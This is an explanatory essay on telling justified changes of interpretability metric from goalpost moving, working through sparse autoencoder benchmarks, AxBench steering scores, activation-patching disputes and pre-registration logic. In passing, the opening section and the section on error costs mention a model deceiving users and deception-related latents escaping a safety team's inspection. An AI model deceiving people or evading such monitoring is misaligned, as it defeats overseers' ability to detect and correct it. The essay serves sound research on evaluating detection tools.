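# How to tell a justified change of metric from goalpost moving in interpretability research

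## What interpretability metrics measure and why changing them is disputed

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks and why it produces their behaviour. Engineers design a network's training procedure but not what the network learns, and they mostly cannot work out what it has learned by inspecting it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the internal mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets the practical standard that people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other goal such as controlling it. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. A model might deceive its users while its output looks fine, and a tool that examines the model's internals might catch deception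 that a test of the output would miss.

The evidence on whether a given tool does this is usually a score. When a method scores badly, its defenders often reply that the test measured the wrong thing, and sometimes they are right. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of what the tests measure, which a small example can introduce.

### A sentence about dogs

When a language model reads "The dog slept by the door," it splits the sentence into words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every piece into a long list of numbers called activations. The list for "dog" presumably carries the information that the word refers to a dog, that a dog is an animal, and that the noun is singular, but single numbers seldom match single concepts. A number that is high for dogs may also be high for legal citations.

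A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this mixing. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes the list of activations, *x*, and computes a second and usually much longer list, *z*, in which only a few entries differ from zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original, *x̂*, from those few entries. Each entry of *z* is a latent. In one formulation that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give in *Position*, training minimises

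‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The design assumes that any one sentence involves only a few of the vast number of concepts found across all text. If that is right, some latent should be active on "dog" and "puppy" and inactive on nearly everything else. The SAE is trained without concept labels, so a researcher has to identify the dog latent afterwards. By May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

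An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to label, so language models label them. One model compares texts that activate a latent strongly with texts that do not, and proposes a description such as "mentions of dogs". A second model receives only the description and predicts which new texts will activate the latent. The accuracy of those predictions is the automated interpretability score. In the variant that *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) calls detection, the second model judges a whole sequence at a time.

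With a linear probe, the researcher chooses a concept in advance, such as dogs. They collect sentences with and without dogs and fit a simple classifier to the model's activations on those sentences. The score is the classifier's accuracy on sentences that weren't used to fit it. The researcher can also fit the probe to an SAE's latents and limit it to a few of them. If the limit is one, the score measures how well a single latent detects dogs.

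Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. For example, a researcher turns up the dog latent, asks the model where to go on holiday, and checks whether the answer mentions dogs and whether it still makes sense.

These scores mean little without a baseline, which is a simpler or established method tested on the same task. A dog latent that picks out 95% of the sentences about dogs is less impressive if a search for the word "dog" picks out 94%. For steering, the obvious baseline is asking the model to mention dogs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list missing baselines among the field's persistent faults. Two large comparisons in 2025, in which SAEs did worse than the baselines, set off the current dispute about SAEs.

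### The construct and its stand-ins

Researchers mostly want to know whether an SAE finds the concepts the model uses. This is a construct, a property nobody can observe directly. Reconstruction error, explanation scores, probing accuracy and steering success are metrics, rules that turn an experiment into a number, and each is a proxy for the construct.

Researchers cannot check an SAE against the "true features" of a language model because those features are unknown, as Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all, and note that calling something a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice. A latent that is active on a dog sleeping indoors could be a latent for dogs, for pets, or for animals indoors, and all three labels might fit every observation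 so far. Ground truth does exist for toy networks whose weights a person has written by hand or compiled from a known program. How far success on these networks carries over to a large model is a separate question.

Each metric can therefore look good while the construct is absent. Take reconstruction error. An SAE may rebuild the activations for "dog" very well by a route that has nothing to do with the model's own computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats good reconstruction as necessary for an SAE to be useful but not as evidence that its latents explain any particular behaviour, and adds that a larger SAE may reconstruct better while splitting one human concept across several latents. Sharkey and colleagues follow this to its limit, an SAE with one latent for every data point, which would reconstruct beautifully and explain very little. (Current SAEs are far from that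 limit. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.)

Explanation scores measure whether a description predicts when a latent is active, but not whether the model uses that latent. Sharkey and colleagues report that people who look at the texts that most activate a direction can often find a plausible story for it, even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily. A recent survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), cites a paper titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If the claim in that title holds generally, a high explanation score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

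A probe with high accuracy shows that the activations contain information about dogs, though the model may never use it. Steering gives better evidence of use because it intervenes on the model, but it shows only that pushing the activations in one direction makes dogs appear in the answers tested. Barez and colleagues note that steering directions derived from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, which suggests that the directions capture surface patterns.

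The choice of metric matters because different metrics can rank the same SAEs differently. Chanin ranked SAEs by a range of metrics and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.44 for SAEs of very different design and 0.08 for SAEs that differed in a single setting, which is the comparison researchers usually need. A team with several similar SAEs and a free choice of metric can probably find one that ranks its preferred SAE first.

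Some metrics turn out to be bad. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests, for example, whether deleting the latents that matter most to a dog probe makes that probe fail while a cat probe still works. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reported that TPP separated an older sparse autoencoder (SAE) design from two newer ones, but acknowledged that its metrics rested on "subjective hypotheses about what SAEs should learn". Eighteen months later, Chanin measured TPP throughout the training of four SAEs. In the version that deletes 500 latents, scores got worse as training went on, so a barely trained SAE beat a finished one. Spurious Correlation Removal, a companion metric, also failed. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, its scores were negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality when it deleted many latents. A researcher who blamed the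 test for a poor TPP score in 2025 would therefore have had a reasonable case, whatever their motive.

### When a change of metric is goalpost moving

Changing a metric is ordinary scientific work and often overdue. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed that simple methods could reach near-perfect scores on the explanation metrics then in use without producing explanations that anyone would reasonably call more faithful. It concluded that developing a useful measure often takes several rounds of proposal and criticism.

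Goalpost moving, more narrowly, means changing the standard of success because of the result, without a reason that would hold had the result been different. The test is whether the same people would have raised the same objection to the metric if the result had been good. Suppose a team's SAE latent for dogs does worse than a linear probe, and the team replies that the comparison was unfair because the probe had labelled examples to learn from and the SAE had none. That may be true, but the test is whether the team would have discounted a win on the same grounds or reported it in the abstract.

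There is decent evidence that people fail this test without noticing. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reviews experiments that come close to testing the counterfactual. In 1977 Mahoney sent experts in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript, with identical methods but different results. The experts rated the methods more favourably when the results supported their own views. In 1979 another team gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it two invented studies of deterrence, and swapped which research design went with which finding. Students on both sides preferred whichever study agreed with them. One supporter praised the choice of states in a study that favoured deterrence, while another found many flaws in that choice when the same design produced the opposite result.

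Mahoney's experiment also had an accidental result. The manuscript contained a genuine typographical mistake that was relevant to the argument, and the reviewers who disliked the findings were significantly more likely to spot it, because their dislike made them look harder. An objection to a metric can arise in the same way. Someone who would never have raised it after a good result may still have found a true fault, which is a valid reason to object whatever the result was. So a "no" to the counterfactual question is grounds for suspicion, but the objection still needs to be examined.

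The question is also useful to ask oneself. In two experiments, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984, *Considering the opposite*) found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

Critics can move goalposts too. Suppose a sceptic asks whether an SAE can find a dog latent. When a team finds one, the sceptic wants it to beat a probe, and then to work on a larger model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a version of this in which sceptics hold that interpretability is merely analysis, and then treat any resulting improvement to a model as outside the field. Potts says this defines the field too narrowly. It also means that no success could count against the sceptics' position.

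Raising the standard can be justified. Sharkey and colleagues regard competitive performance against fair baselines as a higher standard than usefulness, and a critic who applies that standard to every method is being consistent. The counterfactual question can also be reversed to test the critic. If they would have treated failure on the first test as informative, then the method's success on it was informative too. MacCoun's warning applies throughout, since the person alleging goalpost moving may be the biased one.

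### Two errors and what they cost

People who misjudge a change of metric may keep a bad metric and so drop a good method, or accept an excuse and so keep a method that has failed.

Keeping a bad metric mostly wastes research effort. Researchers improve SAEs through many small comparisons, each building on the winner of the last. Chanin argues that when the metric is poor, they put work into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones. A poor metric can also affect whole research programmes. After the 2025 comparisons, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Whether that decision was sensible or a loss depends on whether the tests measured what matters.

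Excusing a failed method also wastes effort, but the greater harm is that people trust a method that doesn't work, which matters much more when they are studying deception than when they are studying dogs. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer, while latents with harmless descriptions continue to contribute to the deception. Such tools can also fail unnoticed, because a steering direction that stops working in deployment raises no error. Potts, an advocate of the field, wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to, so there is little track record to rely on when a tool's score looks doubtful.

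How much proof to demand depends on which error is worse. MacCoun gives a simple threshold from decision theory:

*p*\* = *u*(FP) / [*u*(FP) + *u*(FN)]

Here *u*(FP) is how bad it would be to accept a method that does not work, *u*(FN) is how bad it would be to reject one that does, and *p*\* is how confident one should be that a method works before accepting it. If trusting a useless deception monitor is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the threshold is 0.9. For a tool that only suggests ideas for further experiments, the two errors may be about equally bad, which would put the threshold near 0.5. A safety team and an exploratory researcher can therefore reasonably make different decisions from the same score. But MacCoun points out that the formula does not justify reading the evidence itself differently, so they should still agree on how much the experiment showed.

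Nobody can rerun an experiment with a happier result and watch how its authors respond, so the counterfactual test needs help from things that outsiders can check. Three criteria supply most of it:

1. The researchers chose the new metric before they saw the results.
2. An independent argument, one that does not lean on the disappointing score, ties the new metric to the capability the method is supposed to have.
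3. The method's defenders would accept failure under the new metric as a failure of the method.

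## First step: identify what was changed

Before applying these criteria, a reader has to work out what the reply changed. "The benchmark was unfair to SAEs" could mean that the score measured the wrong thing, that the testers used SAEs badly, or that they compared SAEs with the wrong alternative. Each complaint needs different evidence.

It helps to write out the original result as a chain from claim to threshold. Suppose a team claims that SAEs let people control what a model writes about. The construct is the capability behind that claim, such as the ability to bring a chosen subject into an answer without ruining it. The task might be to turn up the SAE's dog latent, ask the model for holiday advice, and do the same for a few hundred other concepts. The metric scores the answers, the baseline might be a prompt that asks the model to mention dogs, and the threshold is the result that counts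 as success, perhaps matching the baseline. Authors often leave the construct and the threshold unstated, so readers have to infer them from how the authors describe their results.

The next step is to write the same chain for the reply and compare the two link by link. Methods sections and appendices are better for this than abstracts, since authors tend to announce one change and mention the others in passing. It also helps to check whether the reply includes a run of the old method in the new setup. If that run gave the old score, the announced change probably explains the improvement. If it gave a different score, something else changed too.

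### Six kinds of reply

| Reply | What its author concedes | What its author owes the reader |
|---|---|---|
| New metric | The old score is correct as computed | A reason why the old metric misses the construct, and baseline scores under the new one |
| New method under the old metric | The metric is fair, and the method as first tested did badly on it | The old test with nothing else altered, and the number of variants tried |
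| New baseline | The method loses to the old baseline | A reason why the old baseline is no real alternative for the stated purpose |
| New threshold | The scores and the ranking stand | A reason why the lower standard is enough for the intended use |
| Narrower claim | The broad claim fails | A rule for which cases remain, and baseline scores on those cases |
| Different construct | The evidence does not support the capability first claimed | A name for the new capability, a test of it, and a withdrawal of the old claim |

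One reply can fall into several rows. A change of task has no row because it usually amounts to one of the others: testing only some of the cases narrows the claim, and testing a different activity changes the construct. (The argument that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, and not for acting on known ones, is a change of construct.)

The middle column is easy to forget. Someone who responds to a bad score by improving the method has accepted the metric, and can't reasonably call it meaningless if the improved method also scores badly.

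### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other ways of steering. It tested them on two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the automated labels of SAE latents, so each concept came with the latent that supposedly represents it. The steered model then answered ten instructions per concept at each of 14 steering strengths. Responses to five of the instructions determined the best strength for that concept and method, and responses to the other five determined the score.

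A language model, gpt-4o-mini, judged the answers. It gave each one a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer includes the concept (*c*), how well it relates to the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026), a reply to AxBench, includes rated answers that show the effect of using a harmonic mean. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model told a user that the French for "good evening" is "Bonsoir", and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending the Forbidden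 City. The judge gave that answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so the score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1. Because it uses the harmonic mean, AxBench measures a particular construct, in which steering that ruins the answer does not count as control.

The first column of the main results averages over both models and all four layers. The other two columns show results for the layers of the larger model that matter for the replies.

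| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a single steering direction from labelled examples. Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs beat some supervised methods, including linear probes, but did worse than difference in means.

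Wu and colleagues don't state a pass mark, but they call SAEs "not competitive", which implies a threshold of roughly matching the better baselines. They also concede that the labels partly explain the poor result, because automated labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas. If a latent's label is wrong, the latent will fail the test however strongly it affects the model. The obvious remedy, choosing latents with labelled examples, greatly improved the SAEs' accuracy at detecting concepts, but their steering score fell slightly to 0.157.

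### Better latents, or fewer concepts?

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation. Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the text that activates it, but that text reveals little about how the latent affects the model's output. One latent is active on words like "primary". Turning it up either had no effect or made the model write "school school school". Turning up another latent, for hair, produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

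They compute an output score to tell such latents apart. They project a latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find which words it should promote. Then they turn the latent up on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure how far those words rise in the model's predictions. On AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, they dropped latents with an output score below 0.1. The average SAE score was then 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, which they describe as a nearly threefold improvement.

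This is partly a new method under the old metric, but it also changes which concepts are tested, because every AxBench concept comes with one latent. If the dog latent has a low output score, the filter removes dogs from the test instead of finding a better dog latent. The new SAE average covers only the concepts that survive, while the published baseline averages cover all of them. So the claim is now only that SAEs steer well towards concepts whose latents pass the filter. That is still useful, since the output score needs no examples of the concept and a user could compute it beforehand. A fair comparison would need the baselines' scores on the same concepts.

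Arad and colleagues also changed the metric. According to an appendix, they used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a fresh sample of instructions, and they averaged each rating over the answers before taking the harmonic mean. Compared with scoring each answer separately, averaging first can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose one fluent answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Both get 0 when scored separately, but averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 3 / (1 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.2.

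They also ran the SAEs without the filter and got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, where AxBench had 0.191 and 0.140. They attribute the difference to the different instructions or to an unstable judge. Whatever the cause, the filter itself raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of 1.2. About three quarters of the apparent gain over AxBench at layer 31 was present without the filter. The unfiltered SAEs at that layer nearly matched ReFT-r1's published 0.401, which suggests that the two sets of numbers are on different scales.

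Selection seems to help, though by less than the headline figure suggests, and it could still be improved. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that simply taking the latents with the top statistical scores is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Any steering score for SAEs measures an SAE together with a selection rule, so each new rule makes a new method.

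### New labels and easier concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen keep AxBench's aggregate rating but change which concepts and SAE latents it is applied to. They take posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and match latents to the tags that users gave the posts, such as "baseball". They discard rare tags and latents with low output scores, and keep the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents scored below prompting, but on several of the sites it scored about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA.

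Their changes sort as follows.

| Change | Kind of reply | Effect on comparison with AxBench's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from tagged posts in place of automated ones | New method | None by itself |
| Concepts from Stack Exchange tags, best 50 matches only | Narrower claim | Breaks it, unless the baselines run on the same concepts |
| Steering strength tuned for each latent | New method, according to the reply | None: AxBench already did this |
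| Prompting described as possibly unfair | New baseline | None: the scores stay the same |
| Success as coming close to LoRA | New threshold | None: the scores stay the same |

Using supervised labels addresses a weakness that the AxBench team had admitted, so it is reasonable to try, but SAEs were supposed to work without labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen mistakenly write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, when Wu and colleagues chose it separately for every concept. The actual difference in tuning is that Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions per latent and cross-validation, while AxBench split ten instructions in half.

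The change of concepts weakens the comparison most. Prompting also scored better on the new concepts than on the old ones, which Jørgensen and Hansen think may be because the new labels are simpler. LoRA might well have improved too, but its figure is the one AxBench published for its own concepts, so "close to LoRA" compares results from two different tests. The comparison with prompting is sound because Jørgensen and Hansen ran prompting on the new concepts with the same instructions, and there the SAEs scored lower than prompting.

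When they steered with 100 random latents under the original automated labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench, so their setup passes the check that caused trouble for the earlier reply. Latents chosen by their procedure did better than random ones even with the original labels, which is decent evidence that selection itself matters. It is less clear how far this generalises, because they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the available SAEs.

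The objection to using prompting as a baseline is that the model "was originally trained precisely to follow instructions". This objection is weak if the claim is about practical control. Someone who wants a model to mention baseball will ask it to, and this works because of the training. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves accept that prompting's advantage matters for most practical uses.

They have a better argument, but it is about a different construct. They describe steering as "*controlled* damage" that is of limited use in a product but can confirm that a latent's label is right. If turning up the "baseball" latent makes the model write about baseball, the label probably isn't an accident of the dataset. Only the concept rating matters for that purpose, and on that rating the gap to prompting mostly closed. This supports SAEs as a research tool, but not the claim that AxBench tested. The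 paper's subtitle, which says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", doesn't distinguish between the two.

### When both sides accept the measurements

In some disputes, people mostly agree on the numbers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another. If the output changes as predicted, the researcher concludes that the copied activations carry the relevant information. In the form the paper examines, the researcher copies only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, and may use an algorithm called distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that produces the predicted change.

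Makelov and colleagues' simplest example is a tiny network that returns its input. For an input *x* it computes three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0, so the output depends only on the third. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, but only by making the second number nonzero, which no real input does. They call this an interpretability illusion.

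They found something similar in GPT-2. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over some milk. It should name Mary as the recipient, and it tracks the order of the names to do so. Using DAS, they found a direction in one of the model's MLP layers (blocks that process each position in the text separately). Patching this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, measured in log-odds. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation, patching cut the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the right name.

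Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reproduced the central results. Patching flipped the predicted name about 4% of the time in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream (the main channel between layers), close to the original 4.2% and 74.8%. But they rejected the word "illusion". They argued that such cases are "simply discoveries about distributed representations" and that a good method ought to find them.

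They also applied the test for illusions to the tiny network's third number, which everyone agrees is the real route. After they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classified the real route as an illusion too. This result depends on the length of the remaining direction. Rescaling it to unit length makes the hidden numbers (1, 1.6, 1.8) and brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction leaves the same remainder, so the rescaled test classifies both as real, and neither version of the test can tell them apart in this network.

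Makelov and colleagues think a patch should succeed only if its direction is faithful to the computation the model actually performs. Wu and colleagues argue that causal structure is still a fact about the network even if it appears only under intervention. The two groups also disagree about the metric. Wu and colleagues read a 4% flip rate as a failure to find anything in the MLP layer, and point out that a 50% cut in log-odds can leave every prediction unchanged. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently has an effect of that size is significant.

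Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, since rotating the hidden layer's axes turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. But when they replaced the MLP layer's weights in GPT-2 with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect. So a successful patch isn't enough to show that the layer learned anything about names.

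Potts, who co-wrote the reply, revisited the exchange in 2026. He still holds that the structure is mathematically real, but he thinks the substantive question is whether it matters, and he grants that the answer is unclear when no input could activate the pathway. He compares that case to learning that you could sing opera beautifully, but only in impossible cosmic circumstances.

This is a change of construct in the table's terms, and the right response depends on the original claim. The objection succeeds if the claim is that GPT-2 tracks the order of names in this layer, because a pathway that no sentence activates cannot explain how the model handles sentences. If the claim is only that intervening there can shift the model's answer, the patch is direct evidence for it. A team looking for where a model represents an intention to deceive would presumably be making the first kind of claim,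 and would need more than a successful patch.

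## Was the new metric chosen before the results?

Once a reader knows what a reply changed, the next step is to find out whether the researchers chose the change before they saw the results. Someone who sees the results first can pick whichever metric gives a good result, and with enough metrics to choose from, at least one probably will.

### How often a useless method passes

Suppose a team's SAE is useless for the purpose the team has in mind. On any one metric it still has a small chance of looking successful, through a lucky draw of concepts or prompts. Call this chance α and set it at 0.05, so that the SAE fails with probability 1 − α = 0.95. If the team tries *k* metrics, and luck on one has nothing to do with luck on the others, the probability of failing them all is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. In every other case the team gets at least one false success:

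P(at least one false success) = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If a useless SAE has a 5% chance of passing each metric, and the metrics are independent, it passes at least one of seven about 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). With 14 metrics, this rises to 51%. A team can reach seven quickly, because reconstruction error, explanation scores, probing accuracy and steering success already make four, and each has versions that differ in the layer, the judge model or the way of averaging. The 5% figure is a statistical convention, and the true chance for a given metric may be much higher.

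Real metrics are seldom independent. If two of them measure nearly the same thing, a result that passes one by luck will usually pass the other, so the second adds little risk. If all seven always agreed, the chance of a false success would be 5%, the same as with one metric. With partial overlap, it would be between 5% and 30%. (Metrics that tended to disagree could raise it slightly, to 35% at most.) Chanin found very low correlations between metrics' rankings of similar SAEs, which suggests the upper end of the range for such comparisons, although agreement between rankings isn't quite the same as agreement between false successes.

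This can happen without dishonesty, and even without finishing seven experiments. If a team reads some steered answers, notices what went well and then computes only the metric that captures it, the team has still chosen among many possible metrics.

The choice of metric can also change the verdict when chance plays no part. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. If the task is instead to predict the number of re-posts, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both might publish the first result and drop the second. Hofman and colleagues class a change of metric after a look at the test data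 as leakage, meaning that researchers used information from the test in decisions they should have made without it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) treats it as a form of HARKing, a term from psychology for hypothesizing after the results are known.

### How far a late success should move a reader

Bayes' rule turns this into a change of belief. Suppose a reader is 30% confident that a method works, and a team then reports a success under a metric it chose after seeing the results. With that much freedom, the team might report a success with probability 0.9 if the method works and 0.6 if it doesn't. The reader's confidence should become

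0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Now suppose the team had fixed the metric in advance, and that a working method passes it with probability 0.8 and a useless one with probability 0.1. After a success, the reader's confidence should become

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

The difference comes from the ratio of a working method's chance of passing to a useless method's, which is 1.5 for the late metric and 8 for the early one. Choosing the metric after seeing the results raises a useless method's chance much more than a working method's, since the working method would probably have passed anyway. The numbers are invented, but 0.6 is a plausible chance for a useless method with a late metric. If it has a 0.1 chance of passing each of nine independent metrics, it passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61.

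A late success therefore still raises the reader's confidence, in this case by nine percentage points. The team that commits early also takes a risk, because a failure would cut the reader's confidence from 0.3 to about 0.09.

The calculation assumes the reader learns only of the success. If the team publishes its scores on all the metrics it tried, the reader can weigh them directly, and it matters much less when the team chose its metric. Bell and Kampman recommend a similar approach, a "multiverse analysis", in which researchers report the result under every reasonable choice they could have made.

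### Whether prediction beats accommodation

Philosophers of science have long debated a more general version of this problem. A theory accommodates a result if someone built it to fit that result, and predicts the result if it fits without having been designed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before the evidence usually have some reason for it, and that this reason is what supports the hypothesis.

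A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports Whewell's side. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down the same hundred results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two lists are identical, yet nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher's explanation is that getting 99 tosses right by luck is so unlikely that the second person probably has a reliable way of predicting the coin. On this view, which philosophers call weak predictivism, the timing matters because it is evidence about the method behind the list. Strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better in itself, has fewer defenders.

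John Worrall argues in *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) that whether evidence supports a theory depends on whether it was used to construct the theory, not on when it was discovered. His main example is a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers knew about well before general relativity. Einstein didn't use the drift to construct his theory, so it supports the theory as well as a new discovery would. Such evidence is called "use-novel". By this standard, a defender of SAEs may propose a metric after a bad result, provided the result didn't influence the choice. Outsiders can rarely check that, so they check whether the metric was proposed before the result.

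Worrall also considers cases where researchers do use the evidence to fill in part of a theory. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so a physicist calculates it by measuring the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands are good evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave, but they add nothing to the case that it is one. Similarly, the claim that SAEs are useful doesn't specify what they are useful for. A team that looks at seven scores and then announces that SAEs are useful for whatever the best score measures has used the data to fill in that part of the claim. The result helps people who already believed in SAEs decide where to apply them, but it gives a sceptic little reason to start believing.

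Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger in fitting a theory to known data is overfitting, where the theory fits the data so closely that it copies their noise. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and predicts the rest, while Annie sees everything before she forms hers. If both arrive at the same theory, or if a reader can inspect the theories and measure how well each balances fit against simplicity, then knowing how each theory was formed adds no evidence. When the reader can't make that comparison, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. On this view, accommodation, which is Annie's method, is bad only when nothing guards against overfitting. For a metric chosen after the results, the obvious guards are disclosing all the alternatives and testing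 again on new data.

Accommodation, which means fitting a hypothesis to data already collected, can even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that a scientist who already has a hypothesis has a motive to manipulate the data to fit it, but can't have done so if the hypothesis came after the data. A milder version of this worry probably applies to metrics. A team that announces its metric in advance can adjust its setup until the SAE passes, whereas a defender who applies a new metric to a critic's published outputs can't have adjusted the setup to suit that metric.

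All of these positions except strong predictivism treat the date a metric was chosen as a clue to something else, whether that is a reliable method, an independent reason or a guard against overfitting. So choosing the metric after seeing the results weakens the evidence that a good score provides, but it does not refute the argument for the metric.

The eclipse of 1919 shows how a late decision can be sound. General relativity predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Two expeditions produced three results, and one from Sobral in Brazil contradicted the theory. The astronomers discarded it after seeing it, saying that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, defends them because they had evidence that the result was unreliable. Another philosopher, Robert Hudson, doubts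 that the evidence was good enough. Both rightly focus on the evidence about the mirror. Worrall makes a similar point about the astronomers Adams and Leverrier, who proposed an unseen planet specifically to explain the odd orbit of Uranus. Observers then found Neptune.

A good argument against the old metric, though, only stops the bad score from counting against the method. Defenders sometimes write as if it also turned the failed test into a pass. In the earlier example, a successful argument returns the reader's confidence to 30%, and the late good score then raises it to 39%.

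### Rules from clinical trials

Medical researchers have had to turn these considerations into rules because a trial can last for years, and organisers may learn halfway through that they are measuring the wrong thing. A trial's primary endpoint is the outcome used to answer its main question, such as death within five years. Evans (2007) argues in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation* that changing an endpoint may have merit if the decision is independent of the trial's data. He would ask where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed interim data on the endpoint, and who is making the decision.

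Who chooses the new metric matters most, since they should know nothing about the results. In a clinical trial, this can rule out the monitoring committee even if its members have seen only pooled figures, because a very high response rate across both groups, for example, implies that patients on the treatment are responding well. Investigators can also form an impression from their own patients without any formal analysis. The same concern applies with some force to interpretability. A researcher who has worked with SAEs for a year will have a fair idea of which tests suit SAEs, so a metric they fix before the experiment isn't necessarily a blind choice.

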